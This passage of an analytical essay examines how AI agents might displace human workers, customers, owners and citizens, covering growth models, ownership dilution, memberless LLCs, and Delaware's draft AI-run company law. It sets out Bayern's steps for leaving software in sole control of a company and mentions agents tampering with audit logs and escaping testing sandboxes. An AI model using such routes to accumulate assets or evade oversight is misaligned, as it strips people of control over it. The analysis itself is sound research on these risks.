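Suppose making a unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.3 robots, and making a robot uses up 0.4 units of steel and 0.1 robots. (Robots wear out with use, so 0.3 robots means 30% of one robot's working life.) The two companies start with 100 units of steel and 75 robots. They can make 200 units of steel, which takes 40 units of steel and 60 robots, and 150 robots, which takes the remaining 60 units of steel and 15 robots. If they put everything back into production, they make 400 units of steel and 300 robots in the next round, and after ten rounds they have 102,400 units of steel and 76,800 robots.

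If steel and robots both sell for £1, each costs 50p to make, so both companies are very profitable. In the first round they turn a stock worth £175 into one worth £350. GDP is therefore £175, all of it investment. Consumer spending is zero, but both companies have enough customers because they sell to each other.

A loop like this grows by a factor of 1/λ each round, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inputs. Here λ is 0.5, so the loop doubles each round. If λ were above 1, the companies would use up more than they made and the loop would shrink. Today's machines can't sustain such a loop by themselves, because making and maintaining them still takes a lot of human work.

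That human work can be added to the model as food. Suppose the companies need workers, and the workers eat:

| To make one unit of | Steel used | Robots used | Food eaten by workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Robots | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Food | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Starting with 100 steel, 75 robots and 75 food, the economy can now make 125 steel, about 94 robots and about 94 food. It grows by 25% a round instead of 100%. If each good sells for £1 a unit, GDP in the first round is £137.50 and workers eat £75 of it, so household spending is back to about 55% of GDP. An economist who saw that figure might conclude that this economy depends on its consumers.

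But the companies feed these people because they need their labour. If the companies found machines that did the work for less than the cost of the food, the consumers would disappear and the economy would grow faster. After ten rounds, the loop grows to about nine times its original size with workers and more than a thousand times without them. So a high household share of GDP may show mainly that firms still need workers. In 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann analysed growing economies of this kind and also counted what workers consume as an input to production.

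The model leaves out land and energy. Nothing can double forever on a fixed supply of ore and electricity, and as these run short, their owners can charge more. The model also leaves out why anyone would finance the loop, and Alexander couldn't see why a human would. A pension fund with no use for steel or robots could still buy shares in something that doubles every round, as long as it expects to be able to sell them later.

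If people own the loop, they could take 100 steel and 75 robots out of it every round and it would stay the same size. An economy may have no consumers only because its owners are putting off their spending, and those owners haven't lost anything as long as they can change their minds.

### Why companies have no wants of their own

Corporations have always needed an owner or a purpose supplied by people, because a corporation has no ultimate goals of its own. It buys a lorry to make money, and the money belongs to someone who wants it for something else. This is true even of companies that can seem to accumulate wealth for its own sake. Under Warren Buffett, the American conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway paid one dividend in about sixty years and reinvested the rest of its profits. Its shareholders could still sell their shares and spend the money, and Buffett gave away tens of billions of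 dollars' worth of his shares.

An AI agent could itself be a customer. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. If an AI agent ran the charity and pursued mathematics for its own sake, its spending on computers would be final demand in the same sense as a family's spending on a car. The agent might also be an owner, if the law let it hold property.

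The corporate precedent is weakest here, since no corporation has ever been its own final customer. An AI agent that only pursues its owner's goals is like a corporation in this respect, but an agent with its own goals would be a final customer itself, whether somebody designed those goals or they appeared by accident in training.

### Korinek's model of people and machines

Korinek built an economic model around this difference. Standard economics counts feeding a person as consumption and powering a server as investment, because it treats people as agents and machines as objects. Korinek treats them alike. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", he explains in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same." Both absorb resources and supply labour, and the number of each grows or shrinks depending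 on how many resources it receives.

The simplest version appears in Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. Output is

Y = Tᵅ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

where T is a fixed resource such as land or energy, Lₕ and Lₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, Aₕ and Aₘ measure how productive each is, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed resource. Human and machine labour are simply added together, so enough machines can always replace a person.

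Who benefits depends mostly on who owns T. At one extreme, people own all of it. Machines then get just enough to maintain themselves, and people get their wages and all the rent. Korinek says such machines could also be described as "emancipated but broke". At the other extreme, machines own all of T and produce goods solely for machines. The economy works well in either case, so Korinek calls it a fallacy that people are needed to provide demand.

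Even the extreme case that favours people might look alarming in the statistics. Suppose people own everything, machines do nearly all the work, and the owners of land and energy get 30% of output. Then about 70% of output goes to maintaining the machines, and people consume only about 30%. So a fall in household consumption as a share of GDP doesn't prove that people have lost control of the economy.

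Korinek also works out what happens in the long run if machines keep getting more productive. A field can grow wheat or hold solar panels for a data centre, and eventually the data centre can pay more. In the model, human wages and the human population both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. AI agents have no property, so people keep all the rents.
2. AI agents have no use for the fixed resources that people need.
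3. AI agents need something that only human labour can provide.

The second condition looks impossible to meet because AI agents use land and energy. The third depends on the need for labour, which AI agents threaten, so only ownership remains. It could take a long time for machines to price people out, though. Natural resources currently earn only about 5% of global income, so land and energy would have to become much scarcer first.

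Korinek suggests that high-tech corporations may be "harbingers" of such agents, because they absorb large amounts of resources and accumulate wealth while shareholders have little control over them. The Darden article cites the $20 billion that tech companies spent on server farms in 2018. This seems to stretch the comparison too far, because Google and Facebook built server farms to sell advertising aimed at people, and the profits belonged to shareholders, even if those shareholders had little say in running the companies.

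### Owning everything and getting nothing

Ownership might not protect people even if they kept all of it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own every firm and the entire fixed supply of electricity. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. The machine's software determines how its output is split between new machines and consumer goods, and copies itself onto every new machine.

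The software that serves people best has each machine build exactly one replacement and then produce consumer goods until the power runs out. Suppose a copying error creates software that has each machine build 1.01 replacements on average. If nothing stops them, the machines running it double in number relative to the others in about 70 rounds of replacement, and each produces slightly fewer consumer goods.

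If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, markets can stop the faulty version. Its price falls, so firms find it unprofitable to give it much electricity, and it reproduces slowly. If buyers see only a noisy measure of what the machine produced, a small enough error is so hard to detect that it spreads. Ely and Szentes show that as the error gets smaller, its disadvantage in the market shrinks much faster than its advantage in reproduction. Versions that devote even more to reproduction can then invade in turn, and the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. When buyers can't see the software at all, the prices of machines and electricity in this outcome are also zero, so people still own everything, but their property is worthless.

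This is a formal version of Alexander's worry about drift, and it shows why being able to inspect AI agents matters so much. But the model assumes that people can't change the software. Real owners who were getting less and less from their machines would have strong reason to rewrite or scrap them. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich consider the related argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance, and find it uncompelling as it stands. People choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which bulls to breed from. Farmers have bred fairly docile cattle this way, though it helps that they can tell when a bull is dangerous.

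### Who would own the machines

If machines keep serving their owners, it matters a great deal who the owners are. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would make ownership far more unequal. Today, capital needs workers to use it, which partly limits how much the rich gain by saving more. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as people accumulate hammers, the return on hammers falls and wages rise. Once robots can use the hammers, owners can keep accumulating capital without lowering its return or pushing up wages.

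Share ownership is already very concentrated. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. About 42% of Americans hold no shares. Poorer people with wealth often hold it as a house, which would be of little use to an automated economy. The fastest-growing firms may not be on the stock market. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, and ordinary savers can rarely buy into them.

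Others expect today's distribution of wealth to become permanent. Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarises the argument. AI would do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody could get rich by working. Everyone would have an equally good AI investment adviser, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Trammell and Patel think this outcome is too optimistic, because the rich tend to save more and can buy into better investments. In their view, almost everything would eventually belong to those who started rich and saved the most.

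These conclusions depend on several assumptions that could be wrong. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) lists some of them, including how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays taxes on capital. For example, if computer chips lose 30% of their value each year, an investor who earns 35% on them gains only about 5%. Trammell and Patel also favour heavy taxes on capital to prevent the outcome they describe, but whether governments would still have reason to impose them is a question about states rather than firms.

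In all of these accounts, people still own the machines, and a government can tax a billionaire and give the money to everybody else. If AI agents owned the capital, even billionaires could lose their influence.

### How people could lose ownership without theft

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks this is the more likely outcome. His essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they were well placed to profit from factories and railways. But industrialists who started with much less became richer by building kinds of capital that had hardly existed before. In many countries nobody took the aristocrats' land by force, but it came to matter less.

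Crafts found that British landowners' share of national income fell by more than half during industrialisation, though some landowners still did very well. The Duke of Westminster, whose ancestors owned fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, is still one of the richest people in Britain.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that a person can own the AI agent that builds the next great company, whereas an aristocrat couldn't own an industrialist. Christiano points out in *Machine intelligence and capital* that machines, unlike people, can probably be owned and controlled by whoever makes them. If that remains true, the new fortunes will go to the agents' owners. People in general would end up like the aristocracy only if AI agents held assets that no human has a claim on.

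People could lose control of companies through dilution. Imagine a company with 1,000 shares, all owned by people. It needs money for computers, so it sells another 1,000 shares at a fair price to a fund that AI agents run for no human's benefit. People now own half of a company worth twice as much, so they are no poorer. After five such doublings, they own about 3% of it and have lost control of the board. If the fund knows more about the company than the existing shareholders do, it may also buy the shares for less than they are worth, which would make those shareholders poorer.

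People might also hand over their votes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think that agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little human oversight may spread across the economy within a decade. These agents could manage people's shares. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to manage her pension for the highest long-run return, and it votes for boards that reinvest all their profits. If other shareholders' agents do the same, people will soon have little influence over any company's decisions. She still owns her shares and can sell them and spend the money, unless she has put them in a trust that her agent controls and she can't undo. Trammell and Patel expect people to make more use of trusts that limit what their heirs can spend, because in an automated economy a family that spent its fortune could never earn another.

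The most gradual way for AI agents to accumulate resources is to be patient and save more than people do. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, mentions patience as one way they could do this entirely within the property system. Alexander wasn't much worried about his mathematics charity, because it would hold perhaps 0.1% of the money and have only 0.1% of the influence. But that share would grow if the charity saved more than people did.

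Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and AI-run foundations that benefit nobody own 1%. Everything earns 10% a year. People spend half their returns and the foundations reinvest all of theirs. After about 99 years the foundations own more than people do, although people are by then about 125 times as rich as at the start. If everything earned 100% a year, as it might in a very fast-growing economy, the foundations would overtake people in about 16 years.

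Rules could prevent this if they kept up with the economy. American law generally requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. That would stop the foundations from gaining on people at a 10% return, but would delay them by less than two years at a 100% return. A ban on AI agents holding property would work better, as long as nobody could evade it through a trust or a shell company.

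Some people would rather let AI agents own property. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving them self-ownership and the right to make contracts, so that they could pursue their goals within the legal system instead of having to escape it. One reader argued in the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that a peaceful decline in the human share need not be bad if AI agents deserve a say in the future. That argument is a reason to mind displacement less, but people who find corporations a reassuring precedent usually expect humans to stay in charge.

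### Customers without leverage, owners with some

Customers have restrained firms mainly in what the firms sold them. Owners have often failed to control managers, but because they owned the firms, some people still received the profits, while others got little or nothing.

AI agents could remove the need for human customers, since firms can sell to one another and investment also counts as demand. They wouldn't remove human ownership just by doing the work. People would lose it only by having their shares diluted, giving up control of their assets, or letting AI-run entities hold wealth of their own. The law can block all three, so ownership could protect people for much longer than their jobs do, though it does little for those who own nothing.

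Firms would have stopped needing human customers if household spending fell for years while orders for machines kept rising. People would be losing ownership if they, or governments acting for them, could sell and spend a shrinking share of wealth.

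## Whether a company can legally exist without people

A company that had replaced its workers with AI agents and sold only to other companies would still need a few people, because the law requires them. More capable AI agents can remove the need for human labour, but not this legal requirement. It lasts until a legislature repeals it or a lawyer finds a way round it, and people are now attempting both.

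### What company law asks of humans

Delaware's rules matter most in the United States, because the state was the legal home of 68% of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any person or company found a corporation. The corporation must have at least one director, and section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The board has to manage the business or direct whoever does, so it can delegate nearly all the work, to software as well as to staff. The corporation also needs a registered agent, a person or firm in Delaware that accepts legal papers for it.

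The UK's Companies Act 2006 lets one person form a company. A private company needs at least one director and a public company at least two. Under section 155, at least one director must be a natural person, but the others can be companies. Before this rule took effect in October 2008, a British company's sole director could be another company. Since November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, which keeps the register.

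Limited liability companies (LLCs), the most popular form for small American businesses, need fewer people than corporations. An LLC has members instead of shareholders and usually has no board. A written operating agreement sets out who runs it, and in Delaware the manager can be another company. LLCs can own other LLCs, so finding the people behind one may take a long time.

Courts also require companies to act through people. A company sued in American federal court has to appear through a licensed lawyer, and the other side can make it name someone to testify on its behalf. If the company defies a court order, the judge can jail the officer responsible.

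How much these rules restrain a company depends on whether the required person does the job. In the 1990s the residents of Sark, a Channel island with about 600 people, held an estimated 15,000 directorships, often in companies they knew almost nothing about. Like the clerk who signs whatever she is sent, many of these directors satisfied the law for years without doing the job. A British court eventually disqualified one islander who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies.

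But a human director gives a court someone to hold responsible. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board appeared to have had no system for learning about food safety problems. The case settled for $60 million. Other boards could see that directors can be sued for failing to pay attention.

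A director who left everything to an AI agent might get into the same kind of trouble. British directors have a legal duty to exercise independent judgement, so approving whatever the agent proposed would probably breach it. But directors owe this duty to the company, which normally has to bring the case itself, and a company run by that agent would be unlikely to sue.

### Dan-Cohen's Personless Corporation

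In his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, the law professor Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that loses its people one group at a time. An ordinary company with shareholders, managers and workers buys back its own shares until it owns all of them. It then automates its factories, so it no longer needs workers. Finally, computers replace the managers. The resulting company, which he calls the Personless Corporation, still owns its factories, makes contracts and can sue people who break them.

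Dan-Cohen used the story to argue against the aggregate theory, which treats a corporation as only a group of people. Under that theory, the company should have ceased to exist when the last person left, but its property and contracts did not change. He thought an intelligent machine was a better metaphor for a large organisation than a person.

Company law obstructs his first step. A British company can't buy back its shares if others would then hold none, or only redeemable ones. A Delaware corporation can't vote shares it owns in itself, so it couldn't use them to elect a board. The last step would break the rule that directors must be natural persons. These obstacles mattered little in 1986, because no computer could have run the company.

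### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks existing law already permits something close to the Personless Corporation. He set out the method in articles from 2014 onwards. It uses an LLC, because founders can write most of an LLC's rules themselves:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
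3. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but the LLC is. If the software decides to rent a server, the LLC signs the contract and pays from its own account. The software gets most of the practical benefits of owning property and making contracts, and the LLC has no members left to overrule it.

LLC laws normally dissolve a company with no members. A model act that many states have adopted does so after 90 days. However, the act lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and Bayern argued that this one isn't among them. If he is right, the agreement that gives the software control can also let the company continue without members.

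The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not allow a company without people. Legislatures wrote LLC laws for people who wanted to do business together, and a judge would be reluctant to conclude that they had accidentally given software a way to own property. Courts sometimes reject a reading that a statute's wording permits if it would produce a result nobody intended.

Bayern replied that legislatures designed these laws to enforce almost any arrangement the founders choose, and that his argument doesn't depend on an LLC with no members. Someone could form two LLCs, put software in charge of both, and make each the only member of the other. Each company would then have a member, but no person would own or run either one. A court could refuse to recognise this arrangement too, but it would need a reason that didn't also threaten ordinary companies that own one another.

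No court seems to have ruled on either arrangement. Scherer is probably right that a judge who came across one would look hard for grounds to dissolve it. But somebody would have to bring the case, and a company that paid its bills and its annual tax might go unnoticed for years.

### Why such companies would be hard to police

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought Bayern's method might well work and wanted governments to ban it. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), he predicted that companies controlled by software would do best at crime and terrorism, because they have no human controllers to punish. He also argued that governments would struggle to stop them.

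His first reason was that closing Bayern's loophole would achieve little, because software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. The second was that companies can move. An LLC in a state that bans control by software can often re-register in another state within days, without moving any staff or equipment.

Third, governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human in control. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by making most small companies report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Britain has stronger rules on paper, with a public register of the people who control companies and its new identity checks.

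The fourth reason was that governments compete for registrations. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year from companies, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away with laws that favour managers. A state that strictly enforced a ban on software controlling companies would risk losing business to one that didn't.

*How to Count AIs* responds to LoPucki's worry about companies moving away by arguing that a company needs customers and computing power wherever it is registered, so a government could deny it access to American markets and computers unless it complied. This could work well against a large company that sells openly, but it would do less to stop a fraud that needs only a few victims and a rented server.

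### What the bans on AI personhood cover

Several American states have passed laws that stop courts and agencies from treating an AI system as a legal person, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws don't obviously rule out Bayern's method, in which the LLC is the legal person and the software only directs its actions.

An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would have barred AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Such a ban would cover an AI agent with the title of manager, but it would be harder to apply to a human manager who follows an AI agent's instructions.

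The startup ClawBank, which would benefit from the publicity, claims that an AI agent has already formed a company in Ohio. Even if this is true, it may not mean much. Forming an LLC in Ohio takes a short form, a fee and an agent in the state to accept legal papers, and software has been able to fill in forms for years. It would be much more significant if the company had no human member who could shut it down.

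### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware officials want to openly allow AI-run companies as an experiment. A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of company called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage it, and it would need no board, executives or employees. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that some states already recognise businesses governed by blockchain software, but Delaware's proposal stands out because it would make an AI agent the legal manager.

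Each AIC would have a single member, who funds it and is entitled to the profits. The agent runs the business and must keep a signed record of everything it does. The member can change the agent's abilities and training, and can close the company at any time. If the member dies or goes bankrupt, the AIC must wind up. So the draft rules out Bayern's last step, in which the only member leaves and the company carries on.

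An AIC's member doesn't have to be a human, and during the trial it would always be a company or similar entity. It can't be another AIC, but it can be an ordinary LLC, and the draft doesn't say that a human must own that LLC. The draft does require the name of an individual who can act for the member. The AIC's registered agent must also have someone in the office during business hours, but that person only accepts and forwards papers and would be no more of a check on the company than a Sark director.

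Some descriptions of the proposal give the agent more freedom than the draft does. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft, only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

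The AIC must be "adequately capitalized", which means it can pay its debts as they fall due and its assets exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State will set. It must also hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. If the minimum were $250,000, an AIC that owed $1 million would need more than $1.25 million in assets, including at least $250,000 in that form. Delaware sets no such minimum for ordinary LLCs.

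If the AIC has enough capital, its member is generally not liable for its debts or for harm the agent causes. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which includes conduct the member should have known was illegal. The member is also liable for letting the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

The draft doesn't make clear who pays when an agent causes more damage than the AIC can cover. Suppose an AIC with $2 million loses a $50 million lawsuit. The member has a duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, this might make the member pay the remaining $48 million, which would defeat the purpose of the liability shield. A court might instead decide that the shield takes priority and leave the victims to bear the loss. Lawmakers should settle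 this before passing the bill, because it determines how much care a member has reason to take.

Many laws depend on what someone knew or intended, so under the draft a court would also presume that an agent knows any fact it can derive from its training and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. If an agent sold a faulty machine and its training data included the recall notice, the court would start by presuming that it knew about the fault. Fasken thinks it is still unclear how these presumptions would work in practice.

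AICs would operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial lasting 30 months. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole act would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would decide which companies could take part. It could exempt them from particular state rules if the agency responsible for each rule agreed. AICs could not engage in banking and could deal only with companies and other organisations, so an AI-run shop like the one in San Francisco couldn't serve ordinary customers. Officials could shut down an AIC that broke the law or harmed the state's interests.

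As of 30 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill. State Representative Krista Griffith, who helped develop the proposal, said in late October that Delaware's AI Commission still had questions about it, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The legislature returns in January 2027. The bill needs votes from three-fifths of the members in each house because it would impose a $1,000 annual tax on each AIC. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move AICs from the trial into permanent law if they prove beneficial.

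### The argument over the liability shield

Supporters say that AI agents are already doing business, so the state's choice is whether to supervise them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that without supervision the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that no one is clearly accountable today when an agent's transaction goes wrong; an AIC would at least have a name, some money and a member.

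WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calling the AIC "a solution in search of a problem". That seems a fair description of much of the proposal, since a company can already set up an ordinary LLC, let an AI agent do the work and lose no more than it put in. But a court can sometimes make the parent company pay if it used the LLC as a mere instrument of its own business. The draft stops courts from making an AIC's member pay on that ground alone, provided the AIC had enough capital. So it mainly offers companies more certainty that they won't have to pay for what their agents do.

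That certainty could make them less careful. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone, and says the state wants to define who is liable. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, who drafted the bill, has said the liability shield is the incentive for companies to take part. Both accounts could be right, because a rule that makes an AIC liable for an agent's actions also protects the company that owns the AIC.

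Critics also argue that money isn't the only thing that makes people in business behave. Fasken explains that managers worry about losing their jobs, their reputations and their freedom, and that most of them have a conscience. An AIC would have no employee like Cynthia Cooper, the internal auditor who helped expose the fraud at WorldCom. Griffith says a lawyer would review the agent's log, but the agent writes that log. Fasken notes that AI agents have tampered with records and audit logs in recent incidents, so a reviewer would need a way to check the log against what happened.

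In some of these incidents, agents escaped from another kind of "sandbox", the sealed computer systems that developers use for testing. Callahan told WHYY that the difference between the two kinds was "like a firewall and a fire code", and that nobody abandons a fire code because a fire gets through a wall. He is right that a legal trial differs from a sealed computer, but Delaware's trial still depends on being able to stop an agent. Applicants must swear that they can terminate theirs, and if one of them is wrong, an order dissolving the company may not stop the software.

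The public might not hear much about the sandbox. Callahan told a commission meeting that a sandbox would involve regulators and the public "from the start", according to Government Technology. Yet the draft exempts the records that companies submit from Delaware's freedom of information law, with limited exceptions. The committee must publish a final report, but no one can appeal its decisions to admit or remove a company.

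The politics fit LoPucki's fourth reason fairly well. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Norm Ai leads the state's partnership with industry on the project, and Delaware Public Media reports that Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies when so many businesses register there. He may be right about Delaware's interests, but an AIC could also harm people who live outside the state.

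On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to ask for documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he also raised the possibility of regulatory capture and asked for communications going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November.

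Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The governor questioned why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him five days before an election and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. No formal reply appears to have become public. The inquiry may not last, since Democrats take over the House and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). But Burns, a Democrat, said concerns about AI weren't partisan. He also warned that a federal takeover of corporate law could end Delaware's business of registering companies.

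### A company run by AI and owned by people

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes a more ambitious version of the same idea. Its "A-corp" would also be a company run by AI, but the law would require identifiable humans to own it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt that enough businesses would adopt the form voluntarily, so they consider legal mandates.

The A-corp is meant to make it possible to tell which AI did something. Suppose an agent makes seventeen copies of itself to fix someone's internet connection, the copies hire agents from other companies, and one of them breaks into a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say whose agent was responsible.

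Under the proposal, an agent acting for an A-corp would have to present a digital certificate unique to that company. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could let other agents use it for limited tasks. Without the certificate, an agent's action would not legally count as the company's, so a seller could refuse to deal with that agent. Certified actions would be traceable to the human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

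The paper also proposes using the law to influence the AI agents themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that causes harm would lose some of both in court. Its managers would therefore have reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it, and to keep the certificate away from agents with different goals. A-corps whose managers were careless about this would tend to run out of money and disappear. LoPucki thought companies run by software would be especially good at crime, whereas this paper argues that they would make AI agents easier to punish.

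The two views conflict less than they seem to, because LoPucki worried about companies whose controllers nobody could identify, and the A-corp depends on compulsory identification. The A-corp would help with agents that need to buy, sell or borrow legally, but agents that steal what they need would have less need for a certificate.

The harder objection is that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment. Part of the paper's reply is that people could still vote and regulate AI. Human ownership also helps, since the profits would still belong to people. But the competition that removes badly run A-corps might also remove those that pay their owners instead of reinvesting, leaving companies that people own but get little from.

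Owners could prevent this if they could make the company pay them. Delaware's draft gives the member that power, since either the member or the agent can decide to pay out profits as long as enough capital remains. A law for A-corps would need a similar rule, and owners would have to use it even when reinvesting seemed likely to earn more.

### A dependence that the law can keep or repeal

Laws requiring companies to have humans have restrained them somewhat by giving courts and regulators people to question, sue and occasionally jail. But Sark's directors show how little protection people provide when they are directors in name only.

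Legislatures can keep or repeal these requirements, but AI agents can't abolish them by becoming more capable. Bayern's method may already offer a way around them, and Delaware is considering whether to allow companies without human managers but with a member who can overrule the agent. That member would be a better safeguard than a human director who signs whatever an agent gives her. Whether legislatures insist on a human with real power depends partly on whether they still have reason to listen to voters.

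The clearest sign that companies no longer depended on people would be a permanent law that let a company continue when no human could overrule its software or shut it down. An earlier sign would be a steep rise in the number of companies per human director, which Companies House could count today.

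## Whether states will still need their citizens

States have restrained corporations more effectively than workers, customers or shareholders have. Parliament eventually took India from the East India Company. A legislature can also require every company to have a human in charge, or tax the owners of AI companies to support people who own nothing. But this power helps people only if governments keep serving them. One explanation is that governments serve their citizens because they need them, and AI could change that too.

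### The bargain between states and citizens

Kulveit and colleagues take this explanation partly from the sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that European rulers built up their states mainly to fight wars. They needed money and soldiers, but their subjects could hide their goods, riot or run away. So rulers bargained, and over the centuries their subjects got parliaments, courts and public services in return for taxes and military service.

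Charles I of England tried to avoid the bargain. He governed without Parliament for eleven years from 1629, living on customs duties and levies of doubtful legality. In 1640 he had to recall it because he couldn't afford a war with the Scots. Within about a year Parliament had abolished the levies and made him agree to let it meet at least every three years.

Soldiers also had bargaining power. About two-fifths of British men could not vote in 1914. In 1918, after conscripting more than two million men, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to those aged 19 or older who had served in the war.

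The political scientist Margaret Levi added a third need, compliance, in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). Tax offices can't audit everybody, so they rely on most people paying without resisting. Levi argued that people do this when they believe the government keeps its promises and that their neighbours are paying too. A government that breaks its promises has to spend more on inspectors and collects less.

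A state also needs people to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991 a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. But one refusal may not be enough. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the army replaced him and the troops went in.

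The bargain explains some rights better than others. As in the Congo's rubber districts, being needed helped people only if they could withhold what the state needed. Tsarist Russia took taxes and conscripts from its peasants for centuries and gave them very little in return, because landlords and soldiers could force them to comply. Tilly treated Russia as a separate path on which rulers relied on coercion. Swiss women paid taxes but couldn't vote in national elections until 1971.

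A more recent experiment in the Congo supports part of the theory. In 2016 a provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods of Kananga, where most people had never paid a formal tax. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) found that people in the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third. So taxation seems to make people demand more from a government, though the experiment doesn't show that the government gave them more.

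### How much tax comes from work

Rich countries still get about half of their tax revenue from work. In 2023, the OECD's 38 members, mostly rich democracies, got an average of 23.7% of their tax revenue from personal income tax and 25.5% from social security contributions, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Some income tax falls on dividends, rents and pensions, but a separate OECD analysis (2025) found that wages were the largest source of personal income tax in all 29 countries with data.

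Labour taxes made up 51.5% of tax revenue in the European Union in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026). Pensioners and other people without jobs paid 11.6% of those labour taxes, so employees and their employers supplied about 46% of all revenue. The Commission counts taxes on the self-employed as capital taxes, and including them raises the share from work to about 51%.

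Governments usually tax profits more lightly than wages. The OECD's *The taxation of labour vs capital income* reports that in most countries, people with high incomes pay less tax on dividends or capital gains than on wages, partly because dividends and gains are often exempt from social security contributions. So if income moves from workers to owners, governments collect less tax.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, split equally between wages and profits. The government taxes wages at 36% and profits at 16%, and collects another 13 units from consumption and pensions, which is roughly the pattern in the EU. Then AI cuts wages in half, and owners receive the difference:

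| | Before | Wages halve | Wages halve and the profit tax rises |
|---|---|---|---|
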